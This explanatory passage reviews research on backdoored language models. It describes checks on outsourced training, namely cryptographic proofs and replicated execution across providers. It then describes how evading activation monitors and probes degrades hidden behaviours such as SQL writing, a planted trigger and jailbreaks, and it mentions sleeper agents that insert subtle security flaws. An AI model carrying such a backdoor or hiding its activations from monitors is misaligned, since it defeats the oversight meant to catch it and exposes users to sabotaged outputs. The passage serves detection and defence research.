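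A customer who outsources training can check the training itself. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested in 2022 that the trainer could prove cryptographically that it ran the agreed procedure. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, since choosing these dishonestly can be enough to plant a backdoor. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, consider such proofs too computationally demanding at present and offer a check that needs less computation.

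In this method, the customer divides training into short stretches and has other cloud providers repeat a random selection of them. Honest providers return similar models because they start from the same weights and follow the same instructions. A provider that is also training in a backdoor returns a noticeably different model. In a test where half the providers were malicious and each planted its own backdoor, the method identified 99.6% of them. It remained accurate with as few as three providers.

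This method doesn't assume anything about what a backdoor looks like, but it assumes the providers don't collude. It also can't detect poison in the customer's own data, because every honest provider would train the same backdoor into its model. And it doesn't help someone who downloads a finished model from a stranger.

### What evasion costs the attacker

Evading a monitor can make the hidden behaviour work less well. When Bailey and colleagues hid a model's activations from monitors meant to detect SQL, a language for querying databases, the model still wrote SQL but made more mistakes. Similarly, after the attempt to hide the Harry Potter backdoor from a matched reference model, the trigger worked only about half the time.

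Evading detection seems to weaken difficult behaviours more than simple ones. In the jailbreak experiments, attacks that reduced a probe's detection rate from 100% to zero often still succeeded 90% of the time. Evasion may therefore have very little effect on an attack that only makes a model stop refusing requests, but it would probably do more to weaken one that makes the model write working programs with a subtle security flaw, as the original sleeper agents did.
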